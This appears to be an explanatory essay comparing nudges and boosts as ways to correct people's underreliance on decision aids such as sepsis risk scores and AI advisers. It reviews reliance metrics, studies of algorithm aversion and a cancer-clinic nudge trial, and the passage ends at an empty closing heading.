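# Boosting versus nudging as ways to correct underreliance on decision aids

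## What is underreliance on a decision aid, and what are nudges and boosts?

A decision aid is a tool that gives a person a prediction or recommendation for a decision the person still makes. Some are simple, decades-old formulas, such as those that predict an applicant's university performance from grades and test scores. Others are risk scores in hospital software or AI advisers. Many of these aids predict better than the people who use them, but people often disregard their advice. Behavioural public policy, which uses psychology to help people choose better without forcing them, offers two broad kinds of remedy. Nudges change how a choice looks to the person making it, while boosts improve that person's ability to judge.

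Suppose a doctor in an outpatient clinic uses software that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over the past year, the score has been a better guide than her own judgement. A man comes in with a fever, his score is high, and the software recommends testing and treating him at once. The doctor has seen a lot of fevers that week and decides that this one is influenza. She closes the recommendation and sends him home, but he has sepsis.

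The hospital could change the form so that a box marked "follow the recommendation" is already ticked when she opens it, though she can untick it with one click. Or it could add a panel showing her past judgements beside the score's for the same patients, along with what turned out to be true. The panel might show, for example, that she classed 80 of the last 100 patients correctly and the score classed 89 correctly. The ticked box can get more patients tested even if she learns nothing about the score, whereas the panel has an effect only if she reads it and draws her own conclusion.

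### Relying too little and relying too much

Ignoring a decision aid's advice is a concern because formulas have, on average, forecast better than people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) summarises the evidence, using "algorithm" for any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule, from a points checklist to a large statistical model. Paul Meehl's 1954 review of 20 studies found that formulas outperformed human forecasters, and a later meta-analysis of 136 studies on predicting health and behaviour found that algorithms had an average advantage of 10%. Humans did better in a minority of those studies, so the doctor has reason to ask how good this particular score is.

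Underreliance means rejecting or discounting an aid's advice when following it would have led to a better decision. Overreliance means following the advice when it is wrong and the person could have done better. Both terms describe particular cases, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes for a user who decides before seeing the advice. If a doctor's first judgement is wrong and the aid is right, switching to the aid's advice is correct reliance and keeping her judgement is underreliance. If she is right and the aid is wrong, keeping her judgement is correct self-reliance and switching is overreliance.

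The same people can commit both errors. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. A remedy that simply raises the rate at which people follow an aid will shrink one of these numbers and may well swell the other. What one would like to improve is discrimination, the user's ability to follow the aid when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, make the point with a very accurate system: users who accept everything it recommends will perform well, but they are only complying, and they will accept its mistakes too. The review also separates reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor can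 distrust a score and follow it because she has no time to do anything else. (How researchers tell from the outside that someone relies too little is a harder matter than these definitions suggest.)

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues, who named it, give the example of a driver who leaves her usual route and loses 20 minutes. She shrugs off her own mistake, but if her GPS had made it, she might be reluctant to use the GPS again. In their five studies, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet money on it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. A hospital that shows its doctors a decision aid's past results may therefore not persuade them to use it.

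Algorithm aversion is only one cause of underreliance. The doctor may have nothing against algorithms and simply overrate her own judgment, so a hospital that attributes every dismissed alert to aversion will sometimes address the wrong problem. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes the opposite attitude, "algorithm appreciation", in which people follow identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. It treats both attitudes as dependent on context, with aversion often stronger among experts.

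### The two definitions

The word "nudge" in its policy sense comes from the 2008 book *Nudge*, by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They use "choice architecture" to mean the setting in which people choose, such as the order of dishes in a canteen or the layout of a form. A nudge is any feature of that setting that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or greatly changing economic incentives. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid" (quoted in Herzog and Hertwig, 2025, *Boosting*). Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban removes an option. Fining the doctor each time she overrides the score is not a nudge either, because it changes her incentives. A pre-ticked box also fails the definition if she needs six screens and a written justification to untick it, and hospital software could easily end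 up working that way.

The ticked box is a default, the option a person gets by doing nothing. Defaults can influence many people's choices. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2016), in *Nudge Versus Boost*, cite two pension plans that enrolled employees automatically. In the plan with a default contribution of 3% of pay, 28% of employees ended up at that rate, and in the plan with a 6% default, 49% ended up at 6%. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, attribute this to laziness, fear and distraction, and add that the effect is stronger when the default looks like the recommended course. They also note that a designer can seldom avoid setting a default. The exception is required choice, where every box starts empty and the doctor must tick one before the form will close.

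Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig contrasted "boost" with "nudge" in that 2016 paper. They rejected the term "educate" because boosting can also involve redesigning information to suit the way the mind works. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) give a fuller definition, in which boosts target competences, whereas nudges target behaviour. A boost may work on a person's skills and knowledge, the environment, or both. Its aim must be transparent to the person, who can choose whether to accept the boost. In *Moving from nudging to boosting*, Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) argue that public policy should shift its emphasis from nudges to boosts.

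Boosts come in a short-term and a long-term form, and a sepsis problem in Herzog and Hertwig shows the difference. In a certain clinic 10% of walk-in patients have sepsis. This is the base rate, how common an outcome is in the group before anyone considers a test or prediction. Of patients with sepsis, 80% show a particular set of symptoms; of those without it, 10% do. How likely is sepsis in a patient who has the symptoms? Percentages make this hard. Counting people makes it easy:

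- Out of 100 patients, 10 have sepsis, and 8 of those 10 show the symptoms.
- Of the other 90, 9 show the symptoms.
- That makes 17 patients with the symptoms, of whom 8 have sepsis: 47%.

Showing the doctor the figures as counts is a short-term boost that helps with the problem in front of her, while teaching her to convert any percentages into counts herself is a long-term boost.

The same arithmetic applies to decision aids. If an alarm from her risk score takes the place of the symptoms, the 47% is the alarm's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct. More than half of the alarms are false. A doctor who notices only that will dismiss the score, even though each alarm raises the probability of sepsis from 10% to 47%. The panel on her screen can also mislead her. A score with these error rates classifies 89 in 100 patients correctly, but a doctor who never diagnosed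 sepsis would classify 90 correctly and miss all ten who had it. To avoid these mistakes, either the doctor or the panel's designer has to know about base rates.

### Two pictures of the mind

Nudging and boosting rest on different views of how far people's judgement can improve. Nudging grew out of the heuristics-and-biases programme, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the early 1970s. Researchers in the programme catalogued systematic errors in reasoning, and many came to describe the mind as two systems. One is fast, automatic and prone to error, while the other is slow and deliberate and can in principle catch the errors, but is usually too slow to do so. Doctors, managers and politicians make the same mistakes as everyone else, which suggests that experience does little to correct them. If so, it makes sense to design around the errors instead of trying to correct them.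 On this view, the doctor will go on doing whatever takes the least effort, so a nudge makes ordering the blood test the easiest option.

Boosting draws on a rival line of work, the simple-heuristics programme associated with Gerd Gigerenzer. Its researchers accept that people use rules of thumb and ignore information, but they have found that such rules can match or beat more elaborate methods in the right settings. They attribute many errors to confusingly presented information. For example, people who fail the sepsis problem when it is stated in percentages often solve it when it is stated in counts.

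One part of the debate, about feedback, matters a good deal for decision aids. As early as 1983 the psychologist Lawrence Phillips complained that participants in heuristics-and-biases experiments almost never received feedback, and that the field had become "a psychology of first impressions". Herzog and Hertwig make the same point. Experiments in the 1950s and 1960s tended to give people repeated trials with feedback, and a review of that work found human judgement fairly good. The later, harsher findings came mostly from written scenarios that people saw only once. Our doctor's work may resemble either kind of experiment. If she never learns what happened to the patients she sent home, her work is like a series of one-off scenarios, and we shouldn't expect her to learn to sense when the score is right.

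These pictures divide the two camps less cleanly than the boosting papers imply. The account of what nudgers believe comes largely from their critics, and Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig disclose that Hertwig has contributed to the simple-heuristics programme. They define a nudge more narrowly than Thaler and Sunstein did, as something that exploits a documented cognitive shortcoming, because they consider this the new idea in Thaler and Sunstein's book. But Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges Do Not Undermine Human Agency*, calls it "highly inaccurate" to describe the basic point of nudging as the exploitation of biases. His counterexample is the GPS, which nudges drivers but would be useful even to one with no biases. Boosters need no single theory of the mind, only the premise that people's skills and motivation can improve with help.

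### The causal route, and what lasts

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff list seven dimensions on which nudges and boosts differ. These include the target (behaviour or competence), the research each builds on, and the assumptions about the mind behind each. Nudges and boosts also differ in ambition. A nudge is a "local repair" to one kind of mistake in one place, while a boost should equip people for situations the policy maker never sees. Another difference is moral, because a boost needs the person's cooperation and some nudges can work without the person noticing. This moral difference has become a separate debate.

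The two differences that matter most here are how each method changes behaviour and how long the effect lasts. A nudge fits the surroundings to the doctor's mental habits without changing them, whereas a boost changes what she knows or can do and leaves her to decide whether to act differently. Both can lead to the same click when the score is right, but they differ when it is wrong. For example, a patient's heart may be racing because of a drug he takes, while the score counts this as a sign of infection. The ticked box gives the doctor no new reason to catch the error and slightly less occasion to look for it. If she has learned where the score tends to fail, she may catch it. Boosts also require more of her. *From Tool to Teacher* (2026), which applies the distinction to search engine design, notes that boosting takes effort and attention, and works only as far as the user's motivation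 and prior knowledge allow.

The list of seven compares only noneducative nudges, such as defaults, with long-term boosts, such as training. These are the two ends of a range, and several of the most likely remedies for underreliance fall between them.

| Intervention | What the doctor meets | Usual classification | What should remain after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | "Follow the recommendation" is already ticked | Noneducative nudge | Little or nothing |
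| Framing | "Right in 89 cases of 100" in place of "wrong in 11 cases of 100" | Noneducative nudge, if the wording leans one way | Little or nothing |
| Outcome feedback | After each case, the patient's true diagnosis | Boost, if she learns from it; nudgers claim it too | A sense of when the score fails |
| Track record | A panel with her results and the score's on the same cases | Educative nudge or short-term boost | Some memory of the figures |
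| Base-rate training | A short course on working out what an alarm is worth | Long-term boost | A skill she can use with any aid |

### Border cases

The track record is the most contested entry. Sunstein counts disclosure, warnings and reminders as nudges, and a panel of past results is plainly disclosure. He also holds that many nudges are educative. His essay *Misconceptions about nudges* gives calorie labels as an example of an educative nudge and cafeteria layout as an example of a noneducative one. Outcome feedback could also be called a nudge, since Thaler and colleagues list "giving feedback" among the choice architect's tools. Sunstein goes further, writing that "some of the best nudges are boosts".

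Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff concede much of this. They write that educative nudges and short-term boosts "largely overlap", since both are local fixes that demand a little motivation and skill. But they deny that this makes boosting a branch of nudging. No hospital controls every screen and sales brochure its doctors will see, and a doctor who can weigh evidence about a tool keeps that ability when she meets a vendor's flattering display. The reply is fair, but it defends long-term boosts and doesn't settle whether the panel is a nudge or a boost. In practice, that label matters far less than whether the doctor can understand the figures, because disclosing them is often not enough. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff observe that health statistics don't help when they are opaque, overwhelming or misleading.

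Framing can also be either a nudge or a boost. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig accept that turning percentages into counts is itself framing, but they distinguish wording that helps people understand from wording that doesn't. They cite a study in which 80% of respondents said they would probably take a cancer test when told it cut the chance of dying "by around one third". When the same benefit was described as a fall from around 3 in 1,000 to around 2 in 1,000, 53% said so. A hospital could promote its sepsis score to doctors in either way, but only the absolute numbers would let them judge how useful the score is.

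Proponents of nudges usually attribute a default's effect to inertia, while proponents of boosts, as Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig describe them, treat a default as an implicit recommendation from which people learn. On this view, the doctor sees the ticked box, infers that the hospital has checked the score and approves of it, and revises her opinion. She has learned something, but only that someone else approves of the tool.

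Who sets the default can also matter. Herzog and Hertwig count "self-nudging" as a form of boosting. For example, a doctor who has been taught how defaults work could switch on the ticked box herself for the night shifts when she knows she gets careless. They also discuss "nudge plus", a nudge that comes with an explanation and an invitation to reflect, such as a line beside the box stating why the hospital ticked it and where the score does badly.

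### Taking the intervention away

For cases like these, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose testing the intervention by removing it while keeping everything else the same. It was probably a nudge if behaviour goes back to what it was, and more likely a boost if the change persists.

The test gives fairly clear predictions about the doctor for the ticked box and the course on base rates. If the box is unticked, she should return to dismissing alarms at her old rate. After the course ends, she should still be able to work out how likely an alarm is to be right. In one experiment that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite, people who had learned to convert probabilities into counts showed no drop in performance after 15 weeks. The effect of outcome feedback will last after the messages stop if she learned a rule from them, such as "the score overreacts to patients on this drug", but not if she only followed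 the score for a day or two after each embarrassing miss.

The test is weakest in borderline cases, where it is most needed. A short-term boost improves performance only in its own context, so its effect may vanish on removal, as a nudge's does. In their 2025 version of the comparison, Herzog and Hertwig therefore expect effects to persist only for long-term boosts. If the hospital switches off the panel and the doctor slips back into her old habits, the test cannot show whether she had received an educative nudge or a short-term boost.

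Behaviour can persist after a nudge is removed even if the person has not become more competent. A doctor who has clicked past a pre-ticked box 2,000 times may keep accepting the aid's recommendations out of habit once the box is no longer pre-ticked, and she may be no better at telling good recommendations from bad than on the first day. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff allow that a nudge repeated often enough, like a rearranged canteen that people visit daily, may leave a routine behind, and they say that such a nudge has "turned into a boost". That is too generous for decision aids, because a doctor acting out of habit will accept bad recommendations along with good ones.

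A stricter version of the test would therefore remove the display and give the doctor new cases, including some that the score gets wrong. If she has become better at judging when to follow the score and when to overrule it, she has gained a competence. When the display is a track record, she may just remember that the score got 89 right and she got 80, and rely on it accordingly. That memory will help her until tool drift, a change in the aid's accuracy or behaviour after deployment, makes the figures out of date. The habit of asking for a fresh comparison would help her for longer. A hospital can test for this habit by giving her an unfamiliar tool with no panel and seeing whether she asks for a comparison.

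## How can one tell that people rely too little?

A hospital cannot tell that doctors rely too little on the sepsis score just from records showing that they dismiss slightly more than half of its alarms. At the error rates in the sepsis problem, 9 of every 17 alarms are false. A doctor who dismissed exactly those nine would make no mistakes, but a doctor who dismissed a different nine could send home all eight patients who had sepsis.

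Frequent use isn't good evidence of good judgement either. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked about 300 people to predict which university students would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants often agreed with the AI but seldom changed their minds, because their first guesses already matched its predictions. Asking people how much they trust an aid also doesn't establish whether they rely on it too little. In the same experiment, reported trust and the rate of agreement had a correlation of only 0.25, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly.

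### Before and after the advice

To detect underreliance, a researcher has to know what the user thought before seeing the advice, what she decided afterwards, and what turned out to be true. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) connects this procedure to research on advice between people, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides what to do. This procedure has become the norm in research on decision aids too. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave an answer both before and after the advice.

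Where the first answer already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the user relied on it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* notes, so researchers set those cases aside. They sort the disagreements by who was right and calculate two rates:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the user was wrong and the aid right, the share in which she switched to the aid's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the user was right and the aid wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

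Low relative AI reliance means underreliance, and low relative self-reliance means overreliance. A user who is good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice scores high on both.

For numerical estimates, researchers often use the "weight of advice", which is how far the user moved her estimate divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 140 pounds, hears 160 and settles on 145 has given the advice a weight of 25%. The measure shows how far she moved, but not whether she was right to move.

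The most common shortcuts also fail to separate underreliance from overreliance. Eight of the reviewed experiments report how often people agreed with the aid, and eight report how often they switched, but neither measure takes account of who was right. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who disagreed with the AI changed their minds 35% of the time. The AI was right in 73% of cases and people had been right in 67% on their own, so many of their refusals to switch were probably correct. Final accuracy, which 16 experiments report, does take account of correctness, but it can't distinguish a user who rejects good advice from one who accepts bad advice.

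Asking people for an answer first, as the before-and-after method does, may change how they treat the advice. Spillner and colleagues found that people who had to answer first accepted more wrong advice than people who saw the AI's prediction at once, whereas an earlier experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that answering first reduced overreliance. The correct diagnosis can also be hard to establish for patients the doctor sent home. Testing doctors on past cases with known diagnoses avoids this problem, but they may be more careful in a test than on a night shift.

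Judging reliance in hindsight can also be misleading, because a doctor may have had good reasons to reject an alarm that turned out to be correct. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares users with a rational decision-maker who knows how likely the aid and the human each are to be right in a given case. It also weights errors by how bad their consequences are, which matters for sepsis because a missed case is far worse than an unnecessary blood test.

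### A hundred patients

In an invented example, another doctor uses a different sepsis score with 100 patients and records her own diagnosis, sepsis or no sepsis, before she sees the score's. Both are right for 62 patients, only the score for 23, only the doctor for 8, and neither for 7. On her own she would get 70 right, while the score gets 85.

She and the score agree, rightly or wrongly, on 69 patients, so she has a choice to make only in the other 31. She switches to the score's answer in 6 of the 23 cases where only the score is right, and in 2 of the 8 where only she is right. This raises her number of correct answers from 70 to 70 + 6 − 2 = 74. She relies too little on the score in 17 cases and too much in 2.

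Suppose the hospital makes the score's answer the default, and she switches to it in 20 of the 23 cases where switching corrects her answer and in 7 of the 8 where switching makes it wrong. She ends with 83 correct. If the hospital instead trains her to recognise where the score tends to fail, and she switches in 18 of the 23 and 3 of the 8, she ends with 85.

| | Switches when only the score is right (of 23) | Switches when only the doctor is right (of 8) | Correct at the end | Expected if she chose the same number of switches by lot |
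|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 6 (26%) | 2 (25%) | 74 | 74 |
| Default | 20 (87%) | 7 (88%) | 83 | 83 |
| Boost | 18 (78%) | 3 (38%) | 85 | 80 |
| Follows the score every time | 23 (100%) | 8 (100%) | 85 | 85 |
| Perfect discrimination | 23 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 93 | 81 |

Without a remedy, the doctor switches about a quarter of the time whether the score is right or wrong, so she chooses when to switch no better than chance. The default more than triples her switching but doesn't improve her choice of when to switch. All nine extra correct diagnoses under the default come from using a good tool more often. The boost adds 11 correct diagnoses, about six from greater use and five from choosing better when to switch.

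The boost is less impressive beside the fourth row, since a doctor who always followed the score would also get 85 right. When the score is this good, relying on it more helps even a doctor who can't tell its good advice from its bad. But such a doctor can get at most 85 right, and to reach 93 she would have to know when to reject the score's advice.

The decision-theoretic framework divides her shortfall in a similar way, into mis-reliance, which is the loss from following the aid too often or too seldom overall, and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. With no remedy, she switches eight times, which could have brought her to 78 correct answers if she had made every switch in the right case. She is 19 short of 93, so she loses 15 correct answers by switching too seldom and 4 by switching in the wrong cases. A default suits this problem because most of the loss comes from switching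 too seldom. With the default in place, she is 10 short, and 6 of those come from following the score in the wrong cases, so pressing her to use it more won't recover them.

Simpler tests for excessive reliance can be misleading. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three criteria from the literature. One is that people accept an aid's suggestions more often than the aid is right. The boosted doctor's final answer matches the score's in 90 cases, and the score is right in 85, so she counts as relying too much even though she does better than she did under the default. A stricter criterion is that people switch to the aid's answer more readily when it would mislead them than when it would correct them. She switches in 38% of the cases where it would mislead her and 78% of those where it would correct her, so she clearly does not rely too much by this criterion.

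Following an aid exactly as often as it is right is not enough either. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people who do this get everything right if they override the aid only when it is wrong, but their accuracy falls to 33.3% if they make the same number of overrides only when it is right.

A hospital would need far more than 100 patients to use these measures. Overreliance can be seen only in cases where the doctor was right and the aid was wrong. There are eight such cases here, so one changed decision moves the rate by more than 12 percentage points. These cases become rarer as the aid improves.

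### Trading one error for the other

Many remedies in the experimental literature move both switching rates in the same direction. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI model. Some participants also saw a second opinion on every review. These participants accepted less of the AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, because the second opinions often contradicted it. Their accuracy did not change significantly. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to another person or to another AI.

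In another experiment, participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong advice without rejecting right advice more often, but only where the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This evidence is weaker because these participants chose to ask, although the researchers compared them with similar people who saw no second opinions.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found a similar result with 400 people who received advice from a language model. Their three interventions generally reduced overreliance without improving people's ability to tell good advice from bad. The exception was a plain reminder to check the answer, which helped on law-school reasoning questions but not on guessing the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered 36% of the reasoning questions correctly before advice and 46% after it. They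 would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's.

Of the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made it worse, and six found no clear effect. The successes in that review include cognitive forcing, which means methods that make people stop and think, but Lu and colleagues cite these methods as an example of reducing overreliance while increasing underreliance. This work gives good reason to check whether a remedy for underreliance increases overreliance, but it can't show by how much, because most of it aimed to make people more sceptical.

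### Causes and their remedies

The counts show how much a user loses by refusing good advice, but not why she refuses it. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) collects explanations from earlier research and stresses that preferring a human is sometimes correct. The right remedy depends on which explanation applies.

Some people want to keep control. A person may enjoy planning her own holiday even if an algorithm would plan a better one, or want to make her own medical decisions because they concern her own body. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) measured how much control matters to people compared with results. In each of three experiments, about 210 people chose between an algorithm and a human expert. The experiments varied the result each option promised and whether the participant kept the final say.

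When the investment was imaginary, a promised return of 21% instead of 3% affected choices far more than control did. When participants had a real pound to invest, control had no detectable effect. In the dating experiment, however, control mattered more than whether the match was 95% or 75% accurate. That experiment also showed a slight general preference for the human, while the investment experiments showed none.

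These comparisons depend partly on the figures the researchers chose, since a sevenfold return is more tempting than 20 points of accuracy. Participants were also choosing who should decide, whereas a doctor with a decision aid always makes the final decision. If she still feels that she is losing control to the aid, the hospital can let her adjust its output and tell her how many cases she missed by overriding it. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest the second approach, and cite a study in which letting people choose how to train the algorithm reduced aversion about as much as letting them adjust its answers.

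Other people don't know how accurate the aid is, or don't understand how it could be accurate. Sunstein and Gaffe give the example of an algorithm that predicts better than a person's friends which jokes she will find funny. People are more willing to use it once they understand that it matches her tastes to those of many others. The remedy is to give people the aid's track record and a short explanation of why it works. But people who feel they understand an algorithm may also feel more entitled to overrule it.

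A user may know the aid's record and still judge its mistakes more harshly than her own, a reaction that Dietvorst and colleagues studied. The obvious response is to show her both sets of mistakes on the same cases. Praising the aid more is unlikely to help, because it makes the next error more surprising.

Overconfidence can look like dislike of algorithms, but it would lead people to reject advice from anyone. Logg, Minson and Moore separated the two in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). They asked 403 people to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus in a task about air travel. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. The algorithm was the same in both conditions, so the difference reflects people's attachment to their own judgement.

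Another of their experiments compared 301 members of the public with 70 American national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their work. Everyone estimated a man's weight from a photograph and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. They then saw advice attributed either to people or to an algorithm, and could revise their answers. The public relied more on advice attributed to the algorithm than on advice attributed to people. The professionals relied little on either, and when the advice was attributed to the algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

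These experts discounted human advice too, so the finding doesn't prove that experts dislike algorithms, though it is often read that way. It is also limited to the aids of its time. The "algorithm" was an average of other people's estimates, and the accuracy comparison rests on three forecasts made in 2016. The finding does show that experience can make people less open to good advice. A doctor with this problem needs feedback on how her own diagnoses turned out, and praising the tool won't help her much.

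A recent experiment in which people judged X-rays for fractures suggests that caution is another cause. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, found that participants took longer over advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until she has enough to decide. In this model, participants required more evidence before deciding on algorithmic advice, but showed no sign of thinking it less reliable. If that is right, telling such users that the tool is accurate may not address their caution, and they may need more time or an easier way to check its advice.

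Finally, the user may have information that the aid lacks. Sunstein and Gaffe cite research on American bail decisions in which an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges, but the best 10% outperformed the algorithm. They also describe corporate IT staff who rejected an algorithm's recommendations because they foresaw damage to other systems. Low use in such cases needs no correction, and a default could do harm by discouraging good overrides. It is better to give the aid the missing information where possible, such as the drug that makes a patient's heart race.

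Sunstein and Gaffe ask whether anyone could pick out the best judges in time to exempt them. Before-and-after records can help, because they show how often a person's refusals are right. In the invented example, the doctor with no remedy keeps her own answer in 23 disagreements and is right in only 6. She may believe she has private knowledge, but her record doesn't support it. A colleague who was right in 15 of 23 would have a good case for exemption.

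### How common is underreliance now?

There is no general figure for how often people rely too little, partly because experimenters decide how often the aid is wrong. Bo and colleagues gave people good and bad advice equally often, which creates far more chances to be misled than an accurate tool would. Researchers also measure underreliance less often than overreliance, in 8 versus 13 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so they provide little evidence about experienced professionals. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls underreliance understudied and cites work in which people hesitated to accept predictions from models much more accurate than humans, even when the predictions came with explanations.

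The clearest recent evidence that underreliance persists comes from skilled people who had their own answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* describes a quiz tournament in which teams missed good AI advice more often than bad advice misled them. Each team saw suggestions from two AI systems. When the team's first answer was wrong and one system agreed with it, the team rejected the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this. The systems' stated confidence helped little, because when a team and an AI disagreed, choosing the more confident side was hardly better than chance.

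The same teams made the opposite error in another part of the game, where they had to decide in advance whether an AI could answer for them or should be muted. They muted their AIs too late in 73% of these decisions, which is overreliance, and too early in only 18%. When they muted an AI too early, however, they did so by about ten questions on average, in rounds of twenty. One strong team muted its AIs so readily that it would have scored more by leaving them on. The AIs ran on older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some answered only 30% of the questions correctly, so much of the teams' distrust was deserved.

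Overreliance seems to be more common than underreliance when users know little about the subject and the task is hard. Raees and Papangelis report that people without expertise rely more on AI advice as tasks become more complex, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* cites studies that link elaborate explanations to greater overreliance. Chatbots may add to the problem. *The Decision to Verify* describes research in which people who mainly used a chatbot to look things up were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and several said its answers "sounded reasonable".

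Researchers also disagree about which error does more harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that designers of health tools should tackle overreliance first, because a health worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose, whereas "being conservative is usually safe". That holds when the cautious choice is to do nothing new and this does no harm, but rejecting a correct sepsis alarm delays urgent treatment.

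## Do defaults and framing get people to use accurate aids?

In the invented example, the default helped the doctor only by making her use a good tool more often. In American cancer clinics, real reminders and defaults tied to an algorithm have multiplied the rate at which doctors acted on its output, but it is much harder to establish whether they acted in the right cases.

### How each nudge works

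People keep defaults for reasons beyond inertia and implied endorsement. *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* (Roth, Waldman and Erev, 2024) cites two from earlier research. A person who follows a default carries less of the blame if things go wrong. People also measure gains and losses from the default, and because losses feel larger than equal gains, leaving it feels risky. Both would affect the doctor with the ticked box, who would carry more of the blame if she unticked it and the patient turned out to have sepsis.

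A hospital can frame the doctor's task as well as the aid's error rate. For example, it could ask the doctor for a reason not to test a patient instead of a reason to test.

In peer comparison, a doctor sees how often she and her colleagues each do something. Takvorian, Bekelman and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication*, attribute its effect to people's wish to do what others do and what others approve of. A doctor who learns that her colleagues act on the score twice as often as she does may start acting on it more often, whether or not they are right.

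A decoy is an extra option that is plainly worse than one of the others and makes that one look better. A system can also selectively display or emphasise reasons that support its recommendation. Those reasons give the doctor something to check, though they cover only one side. The other nudges give her no way to tell good advice from bad, so they can improve discrimination only indirectly, for instance when a reminder makes her think about a patient she would otherwise have passed over.

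### The Pennsylvania cancer trial

The University of Pennsylvania's health system tried several of these nudges on its cancer clinicians. It wanted them to hold more "serious illness conversations", structured talks about what a patient understands of the illness and wants from treatment. Most patients with cancer die without a record of such a conversation. One reason is that oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months. An algorithm could help them decide whom to talk to.

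Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, describe the trial, which ran in nine clinics from June to November 2019 and involved 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. A machine-learning algorithm used data from electronic health records to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every Thursday it produced estimates for everyone with an appointment in the following week. Each clinician then received three things:

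- An email gave the number of conversations she had held in the past four weeks, with a message comparing her with her colleagues.
- A link in the email led to a list of up to six of her coming patients with the highest risk, described as patients "who may benefit" from a conversation. The list left out anyone with a risk below 10%.
- On the morning of each listed patient's appointment, a text message reminded her to consider having the conversation. She could stop the message by ticking a box beside the patient's name.

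The default in this design is modest. A clinician who did nothing got a text message reminder, but she still had to start a difficult conversation herself.

All the clinics started without the nudges. The researchers then added the nudges at two more groups of clinics every four weeks, in random order, until every clinic had them. Clinicians held conversations at 3.6% of visits by high-risk patients without the nudges and at 15.2% with them.

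The increase had mostly lasted after 40 weeks, by which time the trial had covered 20,506 patients (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*).

| Outcome at 40 weeks | Without the nudges | With the nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by high-risk patients that led to a conversation | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Visits by other patients that led to a conversation | 0.9% | 3.0% |
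| Patients who died and had a conversation on record | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| Patients who died and had cancer drugs in their last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Patients who died and had intensive care in their last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Patients who died in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Eligible patients who entered a hospice before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Among the end-of-life outcomes, only the fall in late drug treatment was statistically significant. Such treatment seldom helps and can make a patient's last days worse, so the fall is probably an improvement. Among the patients the algorithm had flagged, however, the rate went from 8.3% to 7.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

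Conversations with unflagged patients also became about three times as common, although clinicians got no list or text message about them. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians had grown used to thinking about the risk of death. Another possible explanation is that the weekly email counted conversations with all patients, so a clinician could improve her standing by having one with any patient. The clinics mostly saw unflagged patients, who accounted for three in five of the conversations held under the nudges.

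These extra conversations may have been useful. By the end of the study, 35.2% of flagged patients had died, compared with 3.4% of unflagged ones, so the algorithm separated the two groups well. But there were so many unflagged patients that they accounted for 44% of all deaths. A clinician who spoke only to the patients on her list would have missed the people in that 44%.

### What the trial leaves open

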